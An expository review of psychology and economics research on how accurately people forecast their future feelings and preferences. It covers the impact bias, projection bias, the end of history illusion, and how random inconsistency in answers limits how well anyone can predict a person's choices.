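One cause of the impact bias is focalism, the tendency to concentrate on a future event and forget how much else will be going on. In *Focalism*, Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues (2000) studied college football fans, who overestimated how much a win or a loss would affect their happiness in the following days. The fans also overestimated how much they would think about the game, which accounted for at least part of the error. In one version, the researchers first had students fill in a diary of how much time they would spend on activities such as classes, meals and seeing friends. This made their forecasts more moderate, but still too extreme.

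Another cause is that people don't foresee how well they will cope. Gilbert and colleagues compare people's habits of excusing, explaining and reinterpreting bad news to an immune system, and call the failure to anticipate these habits immune neglect. In a small example from the Texas election, Richards's supporters rated Bush 2.93 out of 7 as a future governor before the vote, and expected to think the same a month later if he won. A month after he won, they rated him 3.60, although he hadn't yet taken office, so his performance as governor couldn't explain the change.

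Better evidence comes from experiments that made coping easier for some people than for others. Wilson and Gilbert summarise two of them in a 2005 article also titled *Affective Forecasting*. In one, people who failed to get an attractive job were less upset ten minutes later if a single capricious interviewer had turned them down than if a whole panel had, presumably because one person's opinion is easier to dismiss. In the other, people took unflattering feedback about their personality better from a computer than from a clinician. In both experiments, people who only predicted their reactions did not foresee the difference.

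People explain good events too, and doing so seems to shorten the pleasure. Researchers gave students in a library a card with a dollar coin attached. Five minutes later, students whose card made the gift hard to explain were in a better mood than those whose card made it easy to explain. Other students who were asked to predict these moods expected the opposite.

Paying to keep two holidays open until July protects the friend if his tastes change, but it may also leave him a little less pleased with whichever trip he takes, because people work harder to like what they are stuck with. According to Wilson and Gilbert, people are often happier with choices they can't reverse, yet many pay extra to buy clothes from shops that accept returns.

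Other causes of error have more to do with facts than with feelings. Gilbert and colleagues mention that someone who imagines going blind may picture only one version of it, though going blind can mean anything from a slow congenital loss to a sudden accident. If the event turns out milder than he pictured, his forecast will be wrong even if he knows how he would have reacted to the version he imagined. They also mention mistaken folk theories, such as the belief that getting rich brings permanent happiness, and forecasts that people exaggerate to motivate themselves. For example, a student who tells herself that failing algebra would ruin her life may study harder.

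### Whether people answered the question researchers asked

Another explanation is that many forecasters predicted their feelings correctly. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) point out in *Accuracy and Artifact* that researchers usually describe an event and then ask, "In general, how happy will you feel?" People who have just imagined their candidate winning may take this to mean how happy they will be about the win. Weeks later, the researchers ask how happy they are in general, without mentioning the election. If people interpret the two questions differently, their answers will probably differ even if the prediction was perfect.

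A fan shows focalism if he understands that the researcher is asking about his overall mood on Tuesday and wrongly expects the match to dominate it. If he thinks the researcher is asking how he will feel about the match, he is answering a different question, and his answer does not show focalism.

Levine and colleagues used the 2008 US presidential election to separate how people feel in general from how they feel about an event. They analysed answers from 394 students in California, Texas and Washington, DC, of whom 238 preferred Barack Obama and 156 preferred John McCain. Three weeks before the vote, the students imagined that Obama had won. Half, chosen at random, predicted how happy they would feel in general, and the others predicted how happy they would feel about his election. One to three days after he won, the researchers again divided the students at random and asked half how happy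 they felt in general and half how happy they felt about the result. All ratings were on a scale from 1 to 9.

The wording of the question made almost no difference to the students' forecasts but a great deal of difference to their later reports. Obama's supporters predicted 7.43 for their happiness in general and 7.50 for their happiness about his election, while McCain's supporters predicted 3.01 and 3.06. Among students who later reported their general happiness, both groups' forecasts had been too extreme. Obama's supporters were 0.48 standard deviations less happy than they had predicted, and McCain's were 1.44 standard deviations happier. Among students who reported how they felt about the result, McCain's supporters were about as unhappy as they had predicted, and Obama's were slightly happier.

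Forecasts and reports also correlated at 0.89 when students reported how they felt about the election, but at only 0.30 when they reported their general happiness. Part of the higher correlation arises because it pools supporters of both candidates. Anyone who knew only which candidate each student preferred could have predicted that Obama's supporters would be happier about his victory than McCain's supporters.

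Levine and colleagues then checked how people understood the wording. They asked 99 students how happy they would be in general if their candidate won the next election, then had them choose between two interpretations of the question in each of two pairs. In one pair, 75 per cent said they took it to mean how happy they would be when the result came to mind. In the other, 81 per cent said they took it to mean how happy they would be that their candidate had won. These students also predicted more happiness than those who understood the question as the researchers intended. However, the options that mentioned the election shared more words with the original question, which could have made students more likely to choose them.

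A study of exam grades tested whether clearer questions would make people's forecasts of their happiness more accurate. Two weeks before a psychology exam, 181 students predicted how they would feel if their grade was lower than they expected, as expected, or higher. Some of them first answered two extra questions, about how happy they would feel about the grade itself and whether it would affect their overall mood. This made them unlikely to think that a later question about general happiness was also about the grade. Among students whose grade was disappointing, forecasts of general happiness were 1.94 points too low with the usual wording and 0.63 points too low with the extra questions. The clearer wording therefore removed about two thirds of the error.

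The exam study also allows a rare comparison between predicting an outcome and predicting how it will feel. The students predicted their grades badly, with 60 per cent expecting some kind of A and only 18 per cent getting one. But among those who did worse than they expected, the students asked how they would feel about the grade itself predicted a happiness of 4.34 on average and reported 4.04. As a group, they predicted their reaction to a bad grade far better than the grade itself. Individual forecasts were less accurate, with a correlation of 0.31 between predicted and reported feelings about the grade.

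### The meta-analysis and the argument over it

Levine and colleagues also combined the results of 84 earlier studies, which had 9,870 participants in total. They measured the gap between forecasts and reports as Hedges's g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. A positive value means people forecast more intense feelings than they later reported. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Across all the studies the gap was 0.55, but it depended heavily on what researchers asked after the event and when they asked it.

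| Report of feelings | Average gap (g) | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| In general, after a delay | 0.80 | 0.65 to 0.95 |
| In general, immediately | 0.16 | −0.03 to 0.36 |
| About the event, after a delay | 0.37 | −0.04 to 0.78 |
| About the event, immediately | −0.01 | −0.28 to 0.26 |

The best-known demonstrations of the impact bias belong in the first row, including the results for football fans, with gaps of 0.71 and 1.10, and all six studies in *Immune Neglect*. When people were probably still thinking about the event, the average error was smaller and could have been zero. The third row is the least certain because few researchers had asked about a specific event after a delay.

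Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, replied that this analysis left out many studies that contradicted it, misclassified others, included conditions designed to reduce the bias, and gave some results the wrong sign. They also thought the new experiments' results had other explanations. After correcting what they saw as errors, they concluded that the evidence clearly showed that people also overestimate the initial intensity of their feelings.

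Their corrections do change the numbers. *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2013) reports that the gap for delayed questions about the event rises from 0.37 to 0.53 when the conditions meant to reduce the bias are excluded. With Wilson and Gilbert's coding, the gap for immediate questions about the event rises from −0.01 to 0.50, or to 0.35 if the most disputed studies are left out. But each of these groups had only seven studies, so recoding a few was enough to change the result from no bias to a medium one.

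In a study of spring break, students overestimated both their pleasant and their unpleasant feelings on the trip. The measured impact bias depends on how the holiday is classified. If it counts as a pleasant event, overestimating unpleasant feelings is the reverse of an impact bias, and the two errors can cancel out. The meta-analysis gave this study a gap of exactly zero. Wilson and Gilbert counted the holiday as a good event when scoring pleasant feelings and a bad event when scoring unpleasant ones, so both errors added to the bias. Levine and colleagues object that nobody applied this rule to the other studies, and that it would have reversed the impact bias in several of Wilson and Gilbert's own studies.

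Some of the original coding does look odd. The meta-analysis gives a gap of −0.10 for the breakup study in *Immune Neglect*. The forecasts for new relationships alone produce about that gap, so the meta-analysis seems to omit the forecasts for breakups, which were 1.5 points too low. But including them would have raised the figure in the first row and widened the contrast between the rows.

The two sides also disagreed about what counts as a delay. In one of the 1998 experiments, people read a newspaper story about a child's death and answered a couple of questions about how well written it was before they rated their mood. Wilson and Gilbert thought it absurd to call this a delay, since the readers must still have had the story in mind. Levine and colleagues tested this with a similar experiment. People who had read only a summary predicted how bad they would feel after reading the whole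 story, and their average was 4.92 on a 9-point scale. The average was 4.33 for those who read the story and rated their feelings at once, 3.41 for those who first answered questions about the writing, and 2.93 for those who first watched a neutral two-minute video.

Levine and colleagues seem right to conclude that even a brief distraction reduces the feeling, so only an immediate rating tests whether people can predict its peak. But the immediate ratings were also lower than the forecasts, by 0.29 standard deviations. That difference could be due to chance, but the result doesn't prove that people predict the peak correctly. The experiment also shows that a forecast can become wrong within two minutes. For most readers the feeling had largely faded by then, so someone who declined to read the story because she expected it to upset her would probably have avoided only a brief feeling.

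By the end, both sides agreed that people overestimate how much an event will change their overall mood, and Levine and colleagues' own exam study found some of this bias even with the clearest wording. They still disagreed about how well people predict how strongly they will feel when they are thinking about the event. The election and exam experiments are better evidence on this than the meta-analysis, because they kept the event the same and changed only the question. They suggest that groups of students predict such feelings quite accurately, at least for two familiar kinds of event.

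Which error matters more depends on the decision. Levine and colleagues argue that people often choose by the peak of a feeling, and often should. Parents who lose a child may eventually feel much as they did before on most days, but that is no reason to take less care of their other children. A concert ticket is a simpler case, because the buyer pays for two hours during which she will be thinking about the music. But someone who moves to a larger house will spend most of her time there thinking about other things, so she could correctly predict her delight at seeing the new kitchen and still know little about how she will feel over the next ten years.

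### Getting the level wrong and the order right

Most of these studies measure absolute accuracy. Mathieu and Gosling (2012), in *The Accuracy or Inaccuracy of Affective Forecasts Depends on How Accuracy Is Indexed*, reanalysed earlier studies and found that people's forecasts had poor absolute accuracy but better relative accuracy, meaning that people who forecast stronger feelings than others tended to report stronger feelings.

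The tendency was modest, with an average correlation of 0.28 across 16 studies, according to Levine and colleagues. If the ratings follow a bell curve, then when two people make different forecasts, the one with the higher forecast will also give the higher report about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. The forecasts are therefore better than chance, but they would not be much help to someone deciding which of two people would enjoy a party more.

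In a study of 209 adults in Australia, Moeck and colleagues also measured relative accuracy within each person. Every evening for a week, participants predicted, from 0 to 100, how strongly they would feel four positive emotions (peaceful, relaxed, excited and enthusiastic) and four negative ones (sad, dull, anxious and irritated) the next day. During the day, their phones prompted them up to nine times to rate how they felt at that moment, and in the evening they rated the day as a whole.

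On average, forecasts of positive feeling were 3.3 points higher than the ratings people gave during the day and 2.1 points higher than their evening ratings. Forecasts of negative feeling were 5.7 points higher than the ratings during the day, but matched the evening ratings almost exactly.

These errors are small, but they are averages, in which overestimates and underestimates cancel out. Judging by how much the forecasts and ratings varied from day to day, a typical forecast of positive feeling probably missed that evening's rating by more than 10 points.

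The forecasts' relative accuracy was good for differences between people but only rough for differences between one person's days. If one person's forecasts averaged 10 points higher than another's, her positive feelings during the day averaged about 8.3 points higher. But when she forecast a day 10 points above her own average, her positive feelings that day were only about 2.6 points above her average. The figures for negative feelings were almost the same.

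The evening ratings give a slightly stronger link, equivalent to a correlation of very roughly 0.3 within each person. Someone who used her forecasts to pick the better of two days would be right about six times in ten. The forecasts still helped to predict how people felt the next day after the researchers allowed for how they had felt when making them, so the link is not only due to moods carrying over from one day to the next. The link is probably also weaker because people use the scale a little differently each evening.

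Forecasts for a whole week were less accurate, especially for negative feelings. Before the study began, participants' forecasts of their negative feelings for the coming week averaged about 40 out of 100. Their ratings during the week averaged about 24, and when they looked back at the end, they rated the week at about 32. For positive feelings, the weekly forecasts were again only about 3 points too high. Earlier studies differed even on the direction of such errors. In two of them, people overestimated both kinds of feeling over a week, but in a study by Colombo and colleagues, people underestimated both over two weeks.

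People's daily and weekly forecasts of negative feeling were closer to how they later remembered feeling than to how they said they felt at the time. Moeck and colleagues suggest that this is because people draw on memory both when they forecast and when they look back. The students on spring break showed the same pattern, since they both predicted and remembered more intense feelings than they reported during the trip. So if the woman asks her friend how much he will enjoy a week in the mountains, his answer may be a better guide to what he will say about it in August than to how he will feel while he is walking.

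Each morning for two weeks, 69 Stanford University students and alumni in a second study named the thing they were least looking forward to that day. They predicted how it would make them feel on a scale from 1 to 5, then rated their feelings that evening. They expected slightly more negative feeling than they had (1.86 against 1.71) and slightly less positive feeling (1.59 against 1.76). They overestimated boredom and anxiety most, but were roughly right about sadness and disgust.

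They were also better than the Australians at predicting how their feelings would differ from day to day. When they forecast one point more negative feeling than usual, they reported about half a point more, compared with a quarter of a point in the first study. They had the advantage of forecasting on the morning of the same day, about a particular event, and in the evening the researchers reminded them of what they had written. People do better when they predict and report feelings about the same thing, as Levine and colleagues would expect.

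Even these forecasts depended on events. In 176 of the 703 evening surveys, participants said that the situation had not gone at all as they expected, and in at least 28 of those cases it had not happened. The researchers removed the cases where it had not happened but kept the rest. If a woman dreads a meeting with her manager and he turns out to be in a good mood, her forecast will be too gloomy because she was wrong about his mood. Studies of affective forecasting rarely separate mistakes about events from mistakes about one's own reactions, so they can't show by themselves that feelings are harder to predict than events.

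### From feelings to wants

These experiments measure feelings, whereas a want is a ranking of outcomes. Richards's supporters were about as happy a month after she lost as they had been before. That doesn't show which governor they preferred, and could even suggest that they didn't care. Their opinion of Bush had improved, but it was still well below that of his own supporters. They had adapted to a result they had voted against, but they may still have wanted the other one. *Psychological Forecasting in the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election* (2026) extends the method from feelings to lasting changes in psychological traits, but a trait isn't a ranking of outcomes either.

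Feelings and wants are connected because people often choose what they think will make them happy. In one version of the dating experiment, Wilson, Gilbert and their colleagues offered students what they described as a mood-enhancing herbal drug. Students who imagined losing the date chose a higher dose than students who had just lost it. Because they overestimated how bad they would feel, they chose more of the drug than they would have wanted after actually losing.

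In other cases, a forecast can be badly wrong about feelings and still lead to the right choice. The assistant professors expected their happiness in the first five years to be 5.90 with tenure and 3.42 without it, a difference of almost 2.5 points. People who had been through the tenure decision reported 5.24 with tenure and 4.71 without it, a difference of about half a point. If those averages are right, a professor who could have tenure without giving anything up should take it, as her forecast implied. The error matters if tenure requires a sacrifice, because she might give up six years of weekends for 2.5 points of happiness but not for half a point.

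## Studies of how well people foresee their own tastes and choices

Researchers can test forecasts of wants more directly by asking people to choose something for a later date, then seeing what they choose when the date arrives. Economists who run such tests have mostly looked for projection bias, the tendency to overestimate how much one's future tastes will resemble one's present ones. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003) modelled this bias formally in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*. People in the model know which way their tastes will change but underestimate how much. For example, a man who has just finished a large lunch knows he will want food more by the evening, but underestimates how much more.

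### The projection bias model

In the model, u(c, s) is how much a person values consuming c in state s. The state can be her hunger, her mood, an addiction or anything else that affects her tastes. If her present state is s′, her prediction for state s is

ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − α) × u(c, s) + α × u(c, s′)

The number α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strong the bias is. At 0 she predicts perfectly, and at 1 she expects to want exactly what she wants now.

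Suppose a tub of ice cream is worth 10 to her when she is hungry and 2 when she is full. She shops straight after lunch for an evening when she will be hungry. If α is 0.5, she predicts that the ice cream will be worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, so she refuses to pay 7 for it, even though it will be worth 10 to her that evening. If she instead shops hungry for an evening when she will be full, she again predicts 6, and she may pay 5 for ice cream that will be worth only 2.

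Loewenstein and colleagues note that it makes little difference in their model whether a person misjudges how hungry she will be or how much more she will enjoy ice cream when hungry. The distinction matters more to someone trying to help her. A reminder that dinner won't be ready until nine could correct a mistake about how hungry she will be, but probably not one about how hunger affects her tastes.

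Using a single α is also a simplification, as they acknowledge, because it implies that someone who is neither thirsty nor addicted to cocaine is equally bad at predicting what she would want in either condition. People in the model also never notice their own bias, although many real shoppers know that they shouldn't buy food on an empty stomach.

The same formula covers slow changes, such as getting used to a higher standard of living. Loewenstein and colleagues assume that people enjoy only the spending that exceeds what they are used to, and that spending more now raises what they will be used to later. In an invented example, a woman has £100,000 to spend over two years. She starts out used to spending nothing, but by the second year she is fully used to whatever she spent in the first. Her enjoyment each year is the logarithm of the amount she spends above what she is used to.

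| Strength of bias | Year one | Year two | Year two, above what she is used to |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | £25,000 | £75,000 | £50,000 |
| α = 0.5 | £30,500 | £69,500 | £39,000 |
| α = 1 | £50,000 | £50,000 | £0 |

The stronger her bias, the more she spends early, because she doesn't foresee how quickly the first year's comforts will become ordinary. Over three years, under a common assumption about how enjoyment grows with spending, she would also spend more in the second year than she had planned. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that the bias could lead people to keep postponing retirement in the same way. But they cite some evidence that people predict their retirement dates fairly well, perhaps because many retire at the same few ages.

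### Mugs, dialysis and snacks

People usually want more money to give up an object than they would pay to get it. Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein gave coffee mugs to some participants, who asked $6.37 on average to sell them. Participants without a mug offered $1.85. Each group then guessed the other group's price, and the researchers paid them for accuracy. Buyers guessed that sellers would ask $4.39, and sellers guessed that buyers would offer $3.93. Each guess covered only a little over half the gap between the group's own price and the other group's, which corresponds to an α of about 0.45.

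Those participants were guessing about other people. In an experiment by Loewenstein and Adler, people predicted the price at which they themselves would sell a mug if they had one. When they later received the mug, they asked for significantly more than they had predicted.

Studies of illness provide evidence about larger changes. Loewenstein and colleagues report a study in which healthy people predicted that they would rate life on long-term dialysis at 0.39, where 0 means as bad as death and 1 means perfect health. Dialysis patients rated it 0.56. The gap grew when other researchers made the scale more precise, which is evidence against the objection that patients may just use the scale differently. It shrank when researchers had healthy people think about how patients adapt, so the gap is probably partly due to healthy people failing to allow for adaptation.

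For *Predicting Hunger*, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen visited 200 employees at workplaces in Amsterdam and offered each a free snack for the following week. The employees could choose fruit or less healthy snacks such as chocolate bars and crisps. Some chose just after lunch, and others chose late in the afternoon, when they were likely to be hungry. They were also told which of those two times the snack would arrive. A week later, the researchers came back at the promised time and let everyone choose again.

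The table gives the share of each group that picked an unhealthy snack. The figures for the day itself are approximate because they come from the numbers of people who switched.

| State when choosing, then when eating | Chosen a week ahead | Taken on the day |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry, then hungry | 78% | 92% |
| Full, then hungry | 56% | 88% |
| Hungry, then full | 42% | 82% |
| Full, then full | 26% | 70% |

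The advance choices fit the model. People who expected to be hungry chose more unhealthy snacks, so they took their future hunger into account. But people who were hungry while choosing also chose more unhealthy snacks, even for a time when they would be full.

These results give a rough value for α. If the groups that were in the same state both times chose what they truly wanted, the share should be 26 per cent for people who will be full and 78 per cent for people who will be hungry, a difference of 52 points. Hungry people choosing for a time when they would be full were at 42 per cent, which is 16 points too high and gives an α of about 0.3. Full people choosing for a time when they would be hungry were 22 points too low, which gives about 0.4. The calculation is only a guide, because it uses percentages of people rather than how much they valued the snacks. It suggests that people made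 about 60 to 70 per cent of the adjustment they needed for a change of state they go through every day.

The study used time of day as a proxy for hunger, but office workers at half past four may also be tired or bored, and might want chocolate for those reasons. They would still be projecting from a present state, but not necessarily from hunger.

### Advance choices as instructions

In the snack experiment, about half the people asked for an unhealthy snack a week ahead, but about 83 per cent took one on the day. Roughly 70 of the 99 people who had asked for fruit switched to an unhealthy snack, while only about 5 of the other 101 switched to fruit.

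Projection bias can't explain most of these changes. People who were hungry on both occasions could use their current appetite to predict what they would want in a week, yet 9 of the 11 who had asked for fruit switched to something else. Read and van Leeuwen attribute the switching to the extra weight people give to what they can have immediately.

They illustrate this with two options. One, like the fruit, yields 25 units of benefit at once and 200 later. The other, like the chocolate, yields 100 at once and 100 later. Suppose a person counts any benefit that isn't immediate at half its value. When she chooses what to eat now, the fruit is worth 25 + 100 = 125 and the chocolate 100 + 50 = 150, so she takes the chocolate. When she chooses for next week, none of the benefits are immediate, so she halves them all. The fruit is then worth 112.5 and the chocolate 100, so she orders the fruit.

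She could do this while knowing that she will want the chocolate next week. Read and van Leeuwen compare such people to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. These smokers know how strong the craving is, but they expect to show more self-control later than they are willing to show now.

An advance choice may therefore be an instruction rather than a forecast. Someone stocking an office kitchen who wants to avoid leftovers should buy mostly chocolate, whatever people ordered the week before. If she wants to give them what they would approve of on reflection, those earlier orders could be the better guide. Comparing early choices with later ones can make a deliberate attempt at self-control look like a failure to predict, unless the study, like this one, includes people whose state doesn't change.

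The first choice may also have influenced the second. Many people felt they ought to take the snack they had originally picked, and the researchers had to assure them they could have any snack they liked. If people had not chosen in advance, even more might have taken chocolate.

### When people expect the wrong change

Kahneman and Snell (1992), in *Predicting a changing taste*, found that people often fail to predict the direction in which their tastes will change, which the projection bias model assumes they always get right. Participants predicted how their liking for something would change if they had it every day for a week, and then did so. In the main study they ate plain yoghurt and listened to short pieces of music, and in a pilot study they ate ice cream instead of yoghurt.

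People most often predicted that their liking would fall, even for things they came to like more or dislike less. Liking rose for some people and fell for others, and the changes they predicted had little or no correlation with the actual changes.

Their tastes were also fairly stable over the week, so the failure was narrow. Someone who loved the yoghurt on Monday could be fairly confident of liking it on Sunday, but couldn't tell whether he would like it a little more or a little less. Knowing that he likes yoghurt is enough for most purposes, but the direction of the change matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to eat it every morning for a year.

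People also expect to tire of things faster than they do. When they choose several snacks in advance, they ask for more variety than they want when the time comes. According to *Is variety the spice of life?*, one reason is that they neglect the time between servings. Someone who imagines eating three identical chocolate bars in a row expects to be sick of them by the third, even though the bars will be eaten a week apart. Read and Loewenstein found in 1995 that people asked for less variety when something drew their attention to the interval. The wish for variety should be more accurate when the servings do come close together.

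In these cases people expect too much change instead of too little, so their error is not projection bias. Loewenstein and colleagues wrote that virtually all the evidence they knew of was consistent with projection bias. They named noise as a possible exception, since people living with noise expect to get used to it but often become more irritated. The yoghurt and the chocolate bars look like further exceptions. A helper who corrected every forecast by assuming that tastes will change more than people expect would make these forecasts worse.

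### Coats, cars and swimming pools

Projection bias should affect what people buy, especially things that last. Suppose a tent costs £110 and would give a woman an average of £1 of enjoyment a day for 100 days. She shouldn't buy it. But on a sunny day, a tent seems worth £1.50 a day. If α, the weight she gives to how she feels now, is 0.4, she predicts 100 × (0.6 × £1 + 0.4 × £1.50) = £120 of enjoyment and buys it. On a rainy day, when a tent seems worth 50p a day, she would predict £80 and not buy it.

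If a shopper considering a tent could visit the shop only once, she would be as likely to miss a good purchase as to make a bad one. But most people can go back. A single sunny day is enough for her to buy the tent, and getting rid of it is harder than buying it, so Loewenstein and colleagues conclude that projection bias leads people to buy too many durable goods.

Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007), in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, looked for this bias in orders of cold-weather items. They estimated that if the temperature was 30°F (about 17°C) lower on the day of the order, the probability of a return rose by 3.95 per cent. If that is a proportional rise, 100 returns would become about 104.

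The effect of cold weather on returns is small, but returns are useful evidence because they suggest regret. Someone who needs a coat could sensibly order one on a freezing day, but her need wouldn't make her more likely to return it. However, cold days may attract people who rarely order clothes by post and are less sure of their size. Returns would then rise with the cold even if these buyers had predicted their tastes correctly.

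Busse, Pope and colleagues (2015) analysed more than 40 million vehicle transactions in *The Psychological Effect of Weather on Car Purchases*. They found that the weather at the time of purchase strongly affected whether people bought a convertible or a four-wheel drive, although one day's weather should hardly matter for a car that lasts years. According to NBER's *Projection Bias in the Car and Housing Markets* (2012), a summary of an earlier version, buyers favoured convertibles on warm or sunny days, four-wheel drives after snowstorms, and black cars when it was cold. House buyers also paid more for a home with a swimming pool in hot weather than in cold.

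Some of this could be sensible. A man who has already decided on a convertible may wait for a dry day to test it with the roof down, and snow may prompt a driver to replace a car that was never safe on ice. Busse and colleagues considered a range of such explanations and found that none fully accounted for the effects. Two psychological mechanisms did fit their results. One is projection bias, and the other is salience, meaning that people give more weight to whatever stands out when they choose. A buyer on a sunny day may predict accurately how much she will enjoy driving in the sun and in the rain, but think mostly about the sun when she compares the cars.

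Buchheim and Kolaska studied advance ticket sales for an outdoor cinema, where it is especially obvious that the weather on the day of booking shouldn't count. They give another explanation for why people might let it influence them, which is that they expect present conditions to continue. A woman who books on a sunny Monday for Friday may think that Friday will also be sunny. If so, her mistake is about the weather, and she may be quite right about how much she would enjoy the film in the rain.

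If people buy convertibles in May because they expect more sunshine than they get, they have misjudged the consequences of buying one. If they expect the right amount of sunshine but overrate how much they will enjoy it in November, they have misjudged their wants. Sales records alone rarely separate these mistakes. The snack experiment separates them better, because the researchers told everyone when the snack would arrive, and office workers know roughly how hungry they are at that time of day.

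### Ten years ahead

In most of these tests, tastes change within days or months, and often change back. In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson studied slower changes. Some of their more than 19,000 participants, aged 18 to 68, reported how much their personality, values or preferences had changed over the past ten years. Others predicted how much these would change over the next ten.

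Quoidbach and colleagues compared, for example, how much 30-year-olds expected to change over the next ten years with how much 40-year-olds said they had changed over the past ten. People consistently predicted less change than people ten years older reported. Older people reported less change than younger people did, but they too expected to change even less in the future. Quoidbach and colleagues called this the end of history illusion, because people of every age seemed to think they had finished becoming who they were.

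People said they would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band in ten years' time. Others said they would pay an average of $80 now to see the band that had been their favourite ten years earlier.

These studies compare one group's ten-year forecasts with another group's memories, instead of following the forecasters for ten years, and the memories may be wrong. *Predicting Hunger* explains that people partly reconstruct their past wants from their present ones and from their theories about how people change. Someone who assumes that her tastes have always been the same will report too little change. Someone who believes that people become more conservative with age may remember having been more liberal than she was, and so report too much change. Of these two errors, only the second could produce the illusion, since the first would hide part of it.

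To check the memories, Quoidbach and colleagues used a survey that had measured the same Americans' personalities twice, about ten years apart. The measured change was close to what their own participants remembered and greater than what other participants predicted. This supports the memories of personality change, but it doesn't show whether people accurately remember changes in their tastes, such as their favourite bands. Careless answers and passing moods can also make two questionnaires differ, so some of the measured change may not be real.

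Asking for a single best guess can also make people seem to expect less change than they do. Suppose a man thinks that each of his five favourite things, such as his favourite food, has a 60 per cent chance of still being his favourite in ten years. If a questionnaire asks whether each one will still be his favourite, his best answer is "yes" all five times. He appears to expect no change, though he expects two of the five to change. Similarly, if he rates opera 4 out of 7 and thinks he is as likely to move up two points as down two, his best guess is 4, which hides the change he expects.

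The concert prices partly avoid this problem, because someone who doubts that he will still like the band can offer less. But a band that was popular ten years ago may have grown old or stopped writing good songs, which would lower the price even if people's tastes had not changed.

A better design is to have the same people forecast their preferences and rate them later. Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) released such a dataset in *HorizonBench*. In seven surveys over 13 weeks, 160 people rated 52 everyday preferences on a scale from 1 to 7, including some about food, daily rhythms, risk and planning. Each time, they also predicted their ratings in every later survey. Researchers can use these data to check whether forecasts stay too close to present ratings, without relying on memory. However, 13 weeks is much shorter than ten years, and most people probably need longer than that to acquire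 some tastes.

### Asking the same question again

Repeated questions can help to separate real changes of mind, which a forecaster might foresee, from careless slips, which she can't.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, studied moral choices by showing people pairs of invented kidney patients and asking which patient should get the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including how many children depended on them, how many years of life a transplant would add, how much alcohol they drank before the diagnosis and how long they had waited. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of three to five sessions, spread over up to two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the features in a new order and the patients sometimes switching sides of the screen, so that people wouldn't recognise them.

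When people saw the same pair of patients more than once, they departed from their own most frequent answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the features were more evenly divided or when people took more features into account.

The results cover the 404 of 1,410 participants who passed every attention check and completed at least three sessions. People who give up or fail attention checks may well be less consistent, so the results could understate how inconsistent the general public is. The scoring also makes people look more consistent than they are, because it compares each person's answers with their own most frequent answer. Someone who tossed a coin for each of six answers would match their most frequent answer about 66 per cent of the time on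 average, rather than 50.

Keswani and colleagues also looked for changes in how people decided. They fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session, then checked how often two models of the same person made the same prediction. Models from sessions further apart agreed less often, but the rank correlation was weak, at −0.12. Sixty choices are also few for estimating the importance of eight features, so two models could disagree somewhat even if the person had used the same rule both times.

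The difference between people was much larger than the effect of time. One group of 147 people mostly repeated their answers, and their models mostly agreed. A second group of 153 people were below the median on both measures. A predictor trained on part of each person's own choices and tested on the rest had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the second group than for the first. The gap was only 5 points for a language model trained on everyone's choices together, but that model predicted every group less accurately than the individual predictors did.

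They then trained predictors on one session and tested them on the later sessions. When the training data came from the first, third or fourth session, errors for the unsteady group increased with the number of questions since training. With data from the second session, the increase could have been due to chance. The increase was smaller for everyone else.

Random slips at a steady rate can't produce this pattern, because they would add as many wrong predictions the next day as two weeks later. So either these people's views were changing, or they were answering more and more carelessly. They answered faster than people who also changed their answers often but whose models stayed the same, which could be a sign of carelessness.

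The steady group also changed over the sessions, relying more on the feature that mattered most to them and less on the others. Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations. People may have been tired and taken a short cut, in which case an AI system that allocates kidneys should probably learn from their early answers. Or they may have worked out what they really thought, in which case it should learn from the late ones. The choices would be the same under either explanation, which is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann described. Keswani and colleagues suggest asking people for their reasons as well.

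### How inconsistency limits prediction

Random slips limit how well anyone can predict a person's answers. Suppose a man has a settled view on every yes-or-no question in a survey, but 10 per cent of the time, at random, he gives the opposite answer. Even a forecaster who knows all his views will be wrong 10 per cent of the time, because nothing beforehand indicates which answers will be slips.

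If the survey asks him everything twice, his two answers to a question will match when neither is a slip or when both are. This happens 82 per cent of the time, by the same arithmetic as for the person who said yes at random nine times in ten. If the slips are equally likely on every question, a consistency of r gives a ceiling of

(1 + √(2r − 1)) / 2

The formula gives 0.9 when r = 0.82. The ceiling is about 89 per cent for the 80 per cent consistency in an earlier example. In the kidney study, a change means a departure from a person's usual answer, so no conversion is needed. If all the changes were random, the best possible accuracy would be about 94 per cent for the easiest of the repeated pairs and 80 per cent for the hardest.

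A real change of view has a different effect. Suppose the man keeps making slips at the same rate but also reverses one in ten of his views within a year.

| | Two answers on the same day match | Answers a year apart match | Accuracy a year later, knowing his old views | Accuracy a year later, knowing his new views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slips only | 82% | 82% | 90% | 90% |
| Slips and changed views | 82% | 75.6% | 82% | 90% |

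Repeating a question on the same day gives an estimate of the slips, since few people change their views within an hour. If the answers match less often after a longer gap, the extra mismatches are probably real changes of view. A better forecaster could recover the 8 points lost to changed views by working out which views will change, but no forecaster could recover the 10 points lost to slips.

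Some apparent slips may have causes that a forecaster can observe. If the man says yes to everything when he is tired, a forecaster who knows he slept badly can predict more of his answers, and the true ceiling on her accuracy is higher than the formula gives. But knowing only that a question is hard for him doesn't help her predict more answers. He is more likely to depart from his usual answer on such a question, but that answer remains her best guess as long as he gives it more than half the time.

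The ceiling applies to predicting what the woman's friend will say. If she always acts on his settled view, she will contradict one in ten of his answers but still do what he thinks best. For example, if he agrees to the mountains on nine evenings and says "the sea" on the tenth because he misheard the question, she should still book the mountains.

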